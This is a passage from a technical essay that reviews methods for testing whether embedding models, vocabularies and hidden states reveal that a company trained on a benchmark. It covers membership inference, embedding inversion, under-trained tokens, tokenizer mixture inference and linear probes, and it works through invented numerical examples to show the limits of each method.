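These conditions are very different from those of a commercial service. The training software went through the 10,000 emails 20 times, and nobody outside a large company could train 200 copies of a modern embedding model. Mahloujifar and colleagues explain the method with the example that "remote" and "work" would be unusually close in a model trained on emails from late 2020. But the two words would be close in a model trained on almost any text from that period, so a tester could infer the period of the corpus from their closeness, but not its source.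 The experiments avoid this problem because the other emails came from the same collection. A tester who picked out "special" word pairs in a benchmark and checked them in a commercial model would not have that protection.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also point out that the earlier test needs some texts the tester already knows to be members and works best on strings with rare words, and that Song and Raghunathan do not explain how they set its threshold. An outsider can avoid the first and third problems by comparing the averages of two groups instead of testing single pairs, with a second model as a check.

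### An invented example with 200 pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. The mathematics benchmark's author takes 200 published question-answer pairs and, as controls, 200 unpublished pairs by the same writers. The author sends every question and every answer to the service separately and computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors in each pair. The published pairs average 0.62 and the controls 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each group.

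The standard error of the difference is 0.08 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.008. The observed difference is 0.02, so z = 0.02 / 0.008 = 2.5. If the two groups had the same true average, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur about 6 times in 1,000.

The author instead runs the same 400 pairs through a control model that is older than the benchmark.

| Model | Published pairs | Unpublished pairs | Difference |
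|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model under test | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| Control model | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.015 |
| Excess | | | 0.005 |

The control model cannot have seen the benchmark, yet it shows three quarters of the gap. Perhaps the writers phrased the published answers more like their questions, or the published group happened to contain easier pairs. Only the excess of 0.005 could be due to training. If the control model's similarities also have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the excess is 0.008 × √2 ≈ 0.0113, and z falls to about 0.4.

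The errors are probably not independent, because both models embedded the same pairs, and a pair that is unusually close in one model will tend to be close in the other. The author should therefore subtract the control model's similarity from the tested model's for each pair, then compare the averages of these differences. If the two models' similarities were correlated at 0.9, the standard error would fall to about 0.0036 and z would be 1.4, which is stronger evidence than 0.4 but still weak.

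Cosine similarities from two models also aren't on the same scale, so it is safer to express both gaps in standard deviations. Suppose the control model's similarities had a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.08. The gap would then be a quarter of a standard deviation in both models (0.015 / 0.06 and 0.020 / 0.08), leaving no excess.

None of this rules out that the company trained on the benchmark. A real excess of 0.005 is possible, but detecting it at z = 2.5 with independent errors would require 6,400 pairs in each group, far more than the benchmark has.

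### Stability under small changes

Some embedding models learn from altered copies of the same item. An image model may see two random crops of one photograph and learn to give them similar vectors. *EncoderMI* (Liu et al., 2021) relies on the idea that these vectors should be more similar for photographs in the training data than for new ones. The test makes ten altered versions of each image, obtains their vectors and computes the 45 cosine similarities between them. Its simplest form averages the similarities and classifies the image as training data if the average is above a threshold. A more accurate form passes the sorted similarities to a small classifier. The tester sets the threshold or trains the classifier using a shadow model trained on other images, so the target model only has to return vectors.

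On models that the researchers trained themselves, the classifier was right for 86% to 91% of images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures, depending on how much the tester knew about the target's training. A classifier that used only the unaltered image's vector was right about 50% of the time, so the trace of training was in how the vector changed when the image was altered.

However, each of these models was trained on only 10,000 images, repeated 1,600 times. The test became less accurate as the training set grew, which Liu and Qu attribute to weaker overfitting. It was more accurate when the tester altered images in the same way as in training.

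They also tried the test on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions, and report accuracies of 66% to 75%. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI had not released the training data. The researchers collected "potential members" from Google image search and Flickr using common keywords, and they acknowledge that some may not be members. To get pictures that were certain to be non-members, they joined pairs of pictures side by side. But a random crop of a joined picture may show mostly the left half one time and mostly the right half the next, so the vectors of its crops will vary more even in a model that has seen neither picture. The experiment therefore does not show that the test can detect members of a corpus of this size.

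The benchmark's author could adapt the idea to text by making small changes that leave the problem intact, such as replacing "find" with "determine" or moving a comma, and measuring how far the vector moves. Changing one word matters less in a long question than in a short one, so the control questions would have to be about as long as the benchmark questions. The signal may also be weaker in a model that learned from question-answer pairs, since such training may not include altered copies of a question.

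### Classifiers trained on known members

The scores described so far depend on a guess about what trace training leaves in the vectors. A tester can instead train a classifier to distinguish vectors of known members from those of known non-members. Xin, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Inside the Black Box*, under harder conditions than an embedding service presents. They studied BERT and three related language encoders, which turn text into vectors for other programs to use. In their setting, a company builds a product on the encoder, such as a program that sorts news by topic, and outsiders see only the product's output.

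The classifier learned from 30,000 passages of Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, which all four encoders had trained on, and from non-members, including film reviews. For products built on BERT, 77% to 87% of the passages it labelled as members were members, and it found a similar share of all the members. With only 1,000 known members to learn from, it still scored above 70% on both measures.

Film reviews differ obviously from encyclopedia articles, so a classifier with no access to the encoder might have separated them just as well, as blind classifiers did on the collections that Das and colleagues examined. To address this, Xin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the members and used the paraphrases as non-members. Accuracy then ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 for products that classify texts, from 0.73 to 0.88 for products that pick out names, and from 0.83 to 0.94 for products that answer questions.

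The paraphrases match the originals closely in meaning, as the researchers' similarity measures confirm, but a classifier could still be recognising GPT-3.5's style instead of detecting membership. In the printed examples, several originals are entirely in lower case with almost no punctuation, while the paraphrases have ordinary capitals and full stops. Products with more detailed output leaked more, which the researchers take as a sign that more membership information gets through, but more detailed output would also make the styles easier to tell apart. Running a text-only classifier on the same two groups would have helped to separate these explanations.

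Classifiers on embeddings did much worse in *Embedding Attacks Project Work Report* (Pu and Takhirov, 2024), an internal TikTok study that appears to have drawn members and non-members from the same datasets. The AUC was between 0.46 and 0.61 on models for images, shopping records and text, even though some of the models had fitted their training data perfectly. A test based on the model's loss usually did better. The text and tables disagree about which model produced the lowest figure, so the details are uncertain, but the results overall are close to guessing. Pu and Takhirov conclude that membership is extremely hard to separate from meaning within an embedding.

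An outsider training such a classifier on a commercial service would also need known members. Old Wikipedia articles are a reasonable guess for almost any corpus, but matching non-members are harder to find. A classifier trained on Wikipedia would then have to work on mathematics questions. When Xin and colleagues trained their classifier on one source of members and tested it on another, it found a noticeably smaller share of the members.

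### The déjà vu test

A different approach is to test whether a model can supply a detail that only its training data could have revealed. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) did this with image models in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* They took a piece of a photograph's background, such as a patch of water, and obtained its vector. They then found the nearest vectors among other photographs with known labels. If most of those photographs showed black swans, and the original also had a black swan outside the patch, the model might have memorised the original.

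The model might instead have learned that swans are often found on water. To rule this out, the researchers split the training data into two halves, A and B, and trained one model on each. A photograph from A counts as memorised if model A's vector gives the right object and model B's does not. The score for the whole dataset is the accuracy of the model under test minus that of the reference model. This is the same subtraction as in the 200-pair example, with correct guesses in place of cosine similarities.

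Outsiders can't train a second model on half the data, and even for those who have the data it is expensive. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second model with a cheaper reference. For image models, the reference is either an ordinary classifier or a simple statistical rule that predicts the main object from other objects in the background. For models of images and captions, it is an existing text-embedding model. The resulting scores were close to those obtained with a second model. In one comparison on captioned images, the gap in precision (the share of predicted objects that are really there) was 0.07 with the text-embedding model and 0.06 with the second model. Publicly released image models memorised less than versions of the same models trained on smaller subsets.

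The reference models often disagree about individual photographs. They made the same prediction from the background for only about 40% of images, so the choice of reference model strongly affects which photographs count as memorised. An accusation based on a few striking cases would therefore be unsafe, though an average over a whole dataset is more stable.

Later work also questions whether the score measures memory. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compares it with another measure of memorisation. The déjà vu test scores masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, well above other types of model, but the other measure scores them below. This is probably because filling in hidden parts teaches a model which objects go with which backgrounds, so it guesses well without remembering any particular photograph. *Captured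 by Captions* (2025) adds that the version of the test for captioned images counts only objects, so it misses anything a model remembers about their arrangement or about visual patterns.

For the mathematics benchmark, the question could serve as the background and the answer as the hidden object. The author would embed each question and ten plausible answers, count how often the right answer is the closest, and subtract the control model's success rate. The masked autoencoders suggest that this could go wrong if a newer embedding model is simply better at matching problems to their solutions, which would raise its score above an older control model's on every question. The author would need the unpublished pairs here too, to measure how much of the improvement is unrelated to the benchmark.

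### Recovering a text from its vector

Someone with only a text's vector can often reconstruct much of the text. This is called embedding inversion, and it is easy to mistake for evidence that the model was trained on the text. Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, but not their order. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) later recovered whole sentences by training a language model to generate the text from its vector.

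In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied a later method to two current services. One model generates a text from the vector. The attacker sends this text to the embedding service, and a second model compares the new vector with the target and revises the wording, up to five times. With OpenAI's smaller current model, the method exactly reproduced 47.4% of short health-related instructions, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. It reproduced 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets.

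The service computes a vector from the text a customer submits, so the vector can carry the wording of that text whether or not the model was trained on it. Elaasar and Lopes had a language model write new paraphrases of the general instructions, and their method recovered 19.8% of these exactly. Some of the paraphrases may match sentences that already existed, but OpenAI is unlikely to have trained on a fifth of them. Elaasar and Lopes decline to draw any conclusion about training data from their results.

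The recovery rate depends mainly on how predictable the text is to the attacker's own models, so a higher rate for published questions than for controls may not show that the embedding model was trained on them. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that health questions were recovered well partly because so many of them follow patterns like "What are the symptoms of…". Their study has no comparison in which the attacker reconstructs the text without the vector, so it can't separate what the vector contributed from what the attacker's models would have produced anyway.

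*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) comes closer to testing membership. It repeats the whole-sentence attack, then tests whether an attacker can extract information that was absent from the submitted text but present in the embedding model's training data. It reports some leakage of this kind, after controlling what the attacking model had learned beforehand so that this model could not supply the information itself. The control is essential because an attacker who uses an ordinary language model to read the vectors may get back a benchmark answer that the language model had already learned.

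### Contaminated embedding benchmarks

Embedding models have their own benchmarks, which raise the same question in a simpler form. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (Theron, 2023) compared several models on three public collections of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The collections are older than most of the models, so any of the models might have been trained on them.

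The documented training data of all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular open model, includes Quora Question Pairs, one of the three collections. For ada-002, an embedding model that OpenAI released in 2022, Theron could only speculate from press releases that the training data came largely from the internet. On the Quora questions, all-mpnet-base-v2 separated matching from non-matching pairs with an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.784 for ada-002 and 0.718 and 0.681 for the other two embedding models.

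We would expect ada-002's score from either a strong model that had never seen the Quora questions or a weaker one that had. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases because the models also differ in size, design and the rest of their training data. A fairer test would use new, unpublished question pairs from the same source. If all-mpnet-base-v2 lost more accuracy on these pairs than models that had not trained on the Quora questions, the difference would estimate how much that training had inflated its score. This could still be an underestimate, because training on one part of a benchmark can improve performance on the rest, as it did for Olmo 3.

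Quora's labels may offer another clue. Theron cites an earlier check in which an independent reviewer agreed with Quora's label on only 83.5% of 200 pairs. A model that matched Quora's labels on the disputed pairs much more often than comparable models did would appear to have learned those particular labels. But it could instead have learned Quora's general idea of a duplicate from other data.

### From the embedding model to the chat model

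If a probe finds a convincing excess, it shows only that the embedding model trained on the benchmark. The accusation usually concerns the chat model, and customers cannot normally check how much training data the two models share.

A company might build its embedding model from an early version of its chat model, so that the two share some training data. Even then, it would normally train the embedding model further on pairs of texts. The two stages can use very different data, as they did for the open model all-mpnet-base-v2. Microsoft trained the original model on 160 GB of text, including Wikipedia, news and books. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, then trained it further on a billion pairs, mostly Reddit comments. A tester who found traces of those pairs in the finished model would have learned nothing about Microsoft's corpus. Traces of the mathematics benchmark could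 likewise come from the second stage alone, because question-answer pairs are natural material for that stage and a similarity probe is most sensitive to it.

A probe's false-positive rate can be much higher for the chat model than for the embedding model. Suppose a probe catches 60% of the benchmarks an embedding model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the embedding model trained on 80% of the benchmarks the chat model trained on, and on 40% of those it did not, because the company used them for its search products or collected copies from the web. The probe then flags 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49% of the benchmarks the chat model trained on, and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 27% of those it did not. Its false-positive rate is therefore 27% for the chat model, compared with 5% for the embedding model. Using more question-answer pairs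 will not lower the 27%, because the error comes from the difference between the two training sets. Only information about how the company built the two models can reduce it.

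## Reading token embeddings and vocabularies

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-5, and the benchmark's author can examine this vocabulary and the gpt-oss token embeddings. The vocabulary and the embeddings both depend on the text used to train them, and a sufficiently unusual vocabulary entry might identify some of that text.

### How a vocabulary forms

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. As Hayase, Liu and colleagues explain in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), the algorithm first splits a body of text into words and the words into bytes (for plain English, single characters). It counts how often each adjacent pair occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the text, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

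In a text that contains "hat" five times, "that" four times and "cat" three times, the pair a+t occurs 12 times, so "at" is the first new token. The next merges are h+at (9 times), t+hat (4 times) and c+at (3 times). The tokens "at", "hat", "that" and "cat" get their ID numbers in that order. If the text had contained "cat" five times, "cat" would have come before "that". The order of a vocabulary therefore roughly reflects what was frequent in the text used to build it.

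After the merges, the token "at" stays in the vocabulary even though every "at" in the text is now part of a longer token. Real vocabularies contain many such leftovers. Merges also cannot cross word boundaries, so an English token is rarely longer than one word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so whole phrases can become single tokens.

### Vectors of tokens the model never saw

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the training text gets a vocabulary entry that the model never learns to use. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find these under-trained tokens from a model's weights. The paper is named after "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token notorious for causing erratic model output.

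When a model reads a token, it looks up the token's embedding, also called the input embedding. To score that token as a possible next token, the model compares its last hidden state with a second vector, the output embedding. Some models use the same table for both embeddings, which are then called tied.

When the tables are separate, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token appears in that step's text, except through weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. If each step multiplies an unused token's vector by 0.99997, the vector has 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its starting value, which is typically small. An unused token tends to have a short vector in both cases, so the first indicator is the norm, or length, of the input embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

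Output embeddings behave differently. Every step lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next, and an unused token never gets a push in the other direction. The output embeddings of unused tokens therefore drift the same way. The second indicator is the cosine distance between a token's output embedding Eᵢ and u, the average output embedding of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that the developer reserved:

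C(i) = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A cosine distance near 0 suggests that the token is under-trained. Land and Bartolo use the norm for models with separate tables and the cosine distance for models with tied ones. The norm also depends on how the developer applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, had no weight decay on its embeddings, so they had to use its output embeddings instead.

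Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious. They wrote repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and confirmed a candidate if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They also ran the test on OLMo v1.7's whole vocabulary and found 191 tokens that never reached 1%, of which 175 were in the most suspicious 2%. The indicators also tracked the OLMo team's counts of how often each token occurred in training, across the whole range and not only among the rarest tokens.

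Models that share a vocabulary but not a corpus show most clearly what the method measures.

| Model | Origin of its vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the Pile, its own training corpus | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

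The models with borrowed vocabularies have far more under-trained tokens, probably because their training data had less in common with the text used to build the vocabulary. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. So the embedding vectors carry information about the model's own corpus, and they can give fairly good evidence that a string with its own token was absent from it.

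The norm is a less reliable guide to token frequency in some models. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) reports that frequent tokens have longer vectors in seven embedding tables but shorter ones in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the correlations between norm and frequency are −0.46 and −0.29. Searching for rare tokens by their short vectors in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore turn up some of its most common tokens.

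### The gpt-oss analysis

In September 2025 an independent analyst measured the norms of the token embeddings in gpt-oss. The published sizes show that this was a suitable indicator. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, each vector has 2,880 numbers, and the embeddings take up 1.16 billion parameters. One embedding table needs 201,088 × 2,880 = 579 million parameters, so the model must have two tables.

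About 936 tokens formed a separate group with norms of around 2. These were reserved placeholders, single bytes that almost never occur alone in valid text, and one garbled byte sequence. The English tokens with the largest norms were common words or words typical of reasoning and code, such as "accordingly" (246.7) and "code" (243.7). Among tokens outside the basic English character set, the largest norms were about 195 to 214, for words in languages such as Abkhaz and Armenian and for Chinese phrases that advertise gambling and pornography.

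The analyst then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked three GPT-5 models and both gpt-oss models to translate each one into English and name its language. Each model got four attempts per token. The published results cover 49 tokens. GPT-5 was right every time on 18 of them and never right on 19. On 11 tokens, all five models failed every attempt. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, answered correctly every time, so the phrases are not obscure.

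The number of correct answers for a token tended to rise with the number of search results for the phrase on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Spearman correlation 0.448, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). The analyst concluded that OpenAI had trained both families of models on phrases from adult websites, and suggested more tentatively that some of the text came from GitHub.

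The group with short vectors is the easiest to interpret. The analyst attributed the short vectors to weight decay, but many developers exempt embeddings from it. A norm of 2 over 2,880 numbers is an average size of about 0.04 per number, which could be a random starting value that training never changed. Either explanation implies that these tokens did not appear in the training data. However, the analyst also suggested using the amount of shrinkage to estimate the number of training steps, which could work only if weight decay shrank the vectors.

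The long vectors are harder to explain. If the advertising phrases were rare in training, we would expect their vectors to be short, and the analyst was surprised that they were not. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many tokens with long output embeddings in GPT-2 are rare. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds that clusters of objectionable vocabulary dominate the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and interprets this as a sign that the training data had too much of such text. A high norm in gpt-oss could therefore mean that a phrase was very common, or that it was rare and something else lengthened its vector. The experiment also had no comparison group of Chinese tokens with ordinary norms, so it cannot show whether a high norm predicts that a model will recognise a token.

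The high norms do support a more limited conclusion, that gpt-oss almost certainly processed the tokens with norms near 200 in training, unless OpenAI copied the table from an earlier model. Unused vectors in gpt-oss have norms of about 2, and in a model with separate input and output tables, a token's input embedding can move far from there only if the token appears in the input. The conclusion also covers the 11 tokens that no model translated. The analyst thought it unlikely that the unrecognised tokens were in the training data, but the vectors suggest that they were in gpt-oss's.

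Other evidence also suggests that a model can fail to recognise a token that was in its training data. When the analyst asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with the Malayalam word for "people". It had apparently learned roughly what the token meant but not how to reproduce it. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7% of tokens from Chinese spam and similar text, compared with 88.0% of ordinary Chinese tokens. They suspect that the phrases were in the pretraining data but missing from the later stages that teach a model to answer questions. They give the example of a news page in a public web corpus on which one gambling phrase appears 67 times, before and after the article. They did not test this explanation against GPT-4o's corpus, which only OpenAI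 could do.

No embedding vectors are available for GPT-5, so the evidence about it comes from its translations of tokens. GPT-5 shares a tokenizer with gpt-oss, but the two may have quite different training data, as GPT-2 and GPT-J do. A model receives a token as a single number and cannot read the characters inside it, so if GPT-5 translates a six-character token correctly four times out of four, it has very probably seen that token in training. However, the scoring was rough. For example, one reference translation gives "Law Bin" for two characters that are actually the end of the Chinese word for the Philippines.

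Even where a model was clearly trained on a phrase, the phrase may not have come from an adult website. The analyst found that the recognised phrases often appear on GitHub in spam and in lists of strings for content filters to block. Spammers also plant such phrases on hacked websites. The correlation of 0.448 is unlikely to be chance with about 50 tokens, but phrases with many results on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too. Counting results on an unrelated site as well would have helped to distinguish training on GitHub from training on other sites where the phrases are common. The analysis supports only the claim that OpenAI trained the models on phrases that also occur on adult websites. The same problem arises when forum posts copy a benchmark, because a model can be trained on the text without being trained on its original source.

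### Estimating proportions from the merge order

A tester who has only the vocabulary can still use its order. Hayase and colleagues start from the fact that each merge was the most frequent pair at its step. Suppose the text behind a tokenizer was a mixture of categories, with category i making up a share αᵢ, and let c(i, p) be how often pair p occurs in a sample of category i after the earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair m next, then for every other pair p:

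Σ αᵢ c(i, m) ≥ Σ αᵢ c(i, p)

Suppose a tokenizer was trained on a mixture of English and Python code, with a share α of English. In equal samples of the two, using invented numbers, t+h occurs 90 times in English and 10 times in Python, while a semicolon followed by a new line never occurs in English and occurs 60 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged t+h first, then 90α + 10(1 − α) ≥ 60(1 − α), so English made up at least 36% of the text. If it merged the semicolon pair next, ahead of i+n (50 times in English, 20 in Python), then 60(1 − α) ≥ 50α + 20(1 − α), so English made up at most 44%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Because the samples are never the text the tokenizer was trained on, some of the inequalities conflict, and a linear program finds the shares that violate them least.

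In tests on tokenizers with known mixtures, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and 1.3 points for five kinds of text, such as books, web pages and code. The error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when Hayase and colleagues estimated the shares of ten languages in web text using samples from a different source, Wikipedia. The method also requires the true merge order, which some tokenizer files do not preserve. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) warns that a common conversion of OpenAI's o200k vocabulary, the one behind GPT-4o, lists about 2.3 ways of assembling each token instead of the sequence of merges.

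The method gave plausible results on commercial tokenizers. It estimated that non-English text made up 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 3.2% for GPT-3.5's, and that code made up 63% for GPT-3.5's. These are broad categories, and a single benchmark is far too small to be measured this way. A benchmark of 1,000 questions takes up perhaps 0.4 MB, or 0.004% of the 10 GB of text that Hayase and colleagues used for each test tokenizer. That share is about a fifth of the method's error even in the easy case of five different languages.

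### Estimating a token's frequency from its ID

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how common individual tokens were. A panel of experts and students classified 773 (46.6%) of the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, those with more than two characters, as "polluted". Most of these came from gambling or pornography. The polluted share was 1.0% in Qwen's vocabulary and zero in GPT-4's.

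Their frequency estimates rely on a regularity that holds in many corpora: frequency falls roughly as a power of the token's ID i.

F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ, with b negative

Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on open corpora, where they could count the tokens, and fitted the parameters a and b that relate a token's ID to its frequency. The relationship is loose. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports a Spearman correlation of −0.725 between ID and frequency in a public corpus. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on mC4, a web corpus they could check, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.14%.

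Their main example is the name of a Japanese adult-film performer, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The formula gives the name 0.000085% of the Chinese text. To turn this into a share of web pages, they divided it by the name's share of the text on pages that contain it, which they measured in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The result was 0.5%, so the name must make up about 0.017% of those pages:

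0.000085% / 0.017% = 0.5%

The estimate depends as much on the second number as on the first. If the pages in OpenAI's data repeated the name ten times as densely, the estimate would be 0.05%. As a check, the researchers mixed such pages into the Pile at a rate of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, in which the name became token 181,497. This is close to the real ID, but the agreement is hard to interpret because they seem to have compared a share of Chinese text with a share of the whole Pile, which is mostly English.

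They also write that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". The two IDs differ by only 1.4%, so the formula gives the tokens almost the same frequency. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from weighting tokens by length, because the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (August 2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues make better use of the same regularity. They note that tokens with similar IDs can differ widely in frequency, which a single fitted line ignores. They fit several lines to a known corpus, each with a different proportion of the tokens below it, and read a candidate frequency for a given token ID from each line. The estimate is a weighted average of these candidates, with more weight on those that have many tokens from the known corpus nearby.

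In controlled tests, they report errors as low as 3.00% for single tokens and 3.08% for whole categories. On the tokenizer of SmolLM, an open model with published training data, the errors were 5.7% to 5.8% for tokens and 5.9% to 6.1% for categories. The earlier merge-order method had a category error of 9.1% on the same tokenizer.

An error of 3% for a single token is probably larger than it sounds. In a further test on Pythia's tokenizer, the paper describes the measure as relative error in the logarithm of the token's share. Suppose the other token results use the same measure and a token makes up one millionth of a corpus. The natural logarithm of its share is −13.8, and 3% of that is 0.41. Since e^0.41 is about 1.5, the estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.5. At SmolLM's 5.7%, the factor is about 2.2. This is still a useful estimate of how common a word was, but it could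 not reveal the few extra occurrences that one benchmark contributes.

The method also assumes that a single run of byte-pair encoding produced the vocabulary, because IDs reflect frequency only within one run. It does not apply to vocabularies assembled from several parts.

### The tokenizer's corpus and the model's corpus

Methods that use only a vocabulary describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may be quite different from the model's training corpus. DeepSeek trained the tokenizer for its V3 model on 24 GB of text, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model of that size. For the original LLaMA, Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the model's training data and web pages more than 80%, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, with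 more books because books use more standard vocabulary. Errors in the estimation method may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Developers also reuse vocabularies. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's choice of text, not Meta's. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for GPT-5, more than a year later. A benchmark published in 2025 cannot have influenced that vocabulary, even if OpenAI trained GPT-5 on all of its questions.

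Zhang, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the two corpora may differ, but argue that the tokenizer's text still reflects the developer's choices about composition. The argument is reasonable for questions such as how much Chinese or code a company wanted its models to handle, but it is weak support for claims about a particular dataset, because a developer can easily include a file in one corpus and not the other.

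### Tokens specific enough to identify a dataset

A few tokens can be traced to a single document. Land and Bartolo searched the published training data of StarCoder2's tokenizer for the origin of some strange entries in its vocabulary. Several long ones came from one file that repeats Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, including the Swiss German word "Ostschwizertütsch", came from one file of solutions to a word game. The researchers could trace these tokens only because the data was open. Latin filler text is so common that no one could have identified the Java file from the vocabulary alone.

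Such cases are most common in code, where one large project can repeat an invented name thousands of times. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model were variable names or parts of them, and attributed such tokens to tokenizers that fit large repositories too closely.

Testing many tokens together is more promising than relying on one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a whole dataset was in a tokenizer's training text. It reports strong results for attacks that compare the tokenizer with others the attacker has trained, usually with higher accuracy for larger datasets. The paper also finds distinctive tokens in the vocabularies of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A large code repository or a web forum with its own slang might be detectable this way, but the result would still apply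 to the tokenizer's training text, not the model's.

The mathematics benchmark is much harder to detect. Suppose the company trained its tokenizer on 24 GB of text, or about 6 billion tokens, and the last string to get its own entry made up one ten-millionth of those tokens. A string would then need to occur about 600 times. If the text contained one copy of the benchmark, only a string that appears in 600 of the 1,000 questions could get an entry through the benchmark alone. Words that appear that often, such as "find" and "number", are just as common in every other collection of mathematics problems.

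## Training a classifier on hidden states

The weights of an open model such as gpt-oss allow a more sensitive test than its vocabulary does. The benchmark's author can run each question through the model and record the hidden states, which depend on the exact wording. Nobody knows in advance which of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state would differ if the model had been trained on the question, so testers usually train a classifier to find the difference.

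### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To build one, the tester needs some known members and some known non-members. The tester runs them all through the model and records one vector per text at a chosen layer, usually the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. The tester then fits this formula, called logistic regression:

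P(member | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Fitting finds the w and b that make the known labels most probable. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A text with h = (1.2, 0.4) would score 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, which the formula turns into a probability of 73%. A text with h = (0.3, 0.6) would score −1, which gives a probability of 27%.

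A probe with more weights than training texts can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its performance on texts it wasn't fitted to is informative. A high score on those texts shows only that the model's vectors for the two groups differ consistently. The difference could come from membership, or from the texts' period, subject or style, which hidden states also reflect. A low score is only weak evidence against membership, because a trace of membership could be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum misses.

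*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) argues that, for a benchmark, the tester should read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the answer. A hidden state read after the answer can reflect whether the model rates the answer as plausible, so the probe may detect that the model does well on the questions, whether or not it was trained on them.

### Making known members with a proxy model

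Outsiders rarely have known members of a model's corpus. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, get around this by creating some:

1. Collect texts that the model has not seen. These can be texts published after its release, or new ones that ChatGPT writes in imitation of examples from the collection under test.
2. Label a random half of them "members" and fine-tune a copy of the model on that half for two passes. The copy is called the proxy model.
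3. Insert every text into a template that ends by asking whether the statement is correct. Run it through the proxy and record the last token's hidden state at one layer.
4. Fit a linear probe that separates the two halves.
5. Run the texts in question through the original model and apply the probe to their hidden states.

Because the halves are random, the probe in step 4 cannot learn to separate old texts from new ones. Step 5 is the weak point because it assumes that two recent passes over a hundred or so texts leave the same kind of trace as an occurrence somewhere in a full training run. Braun objects that Liu and colleagues never test this. One of their results suggests that the trace depends on how the tester makes the proxy. The AUC on WikiMIA fell from 0.743 to 0.627 when they used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters to save compute.

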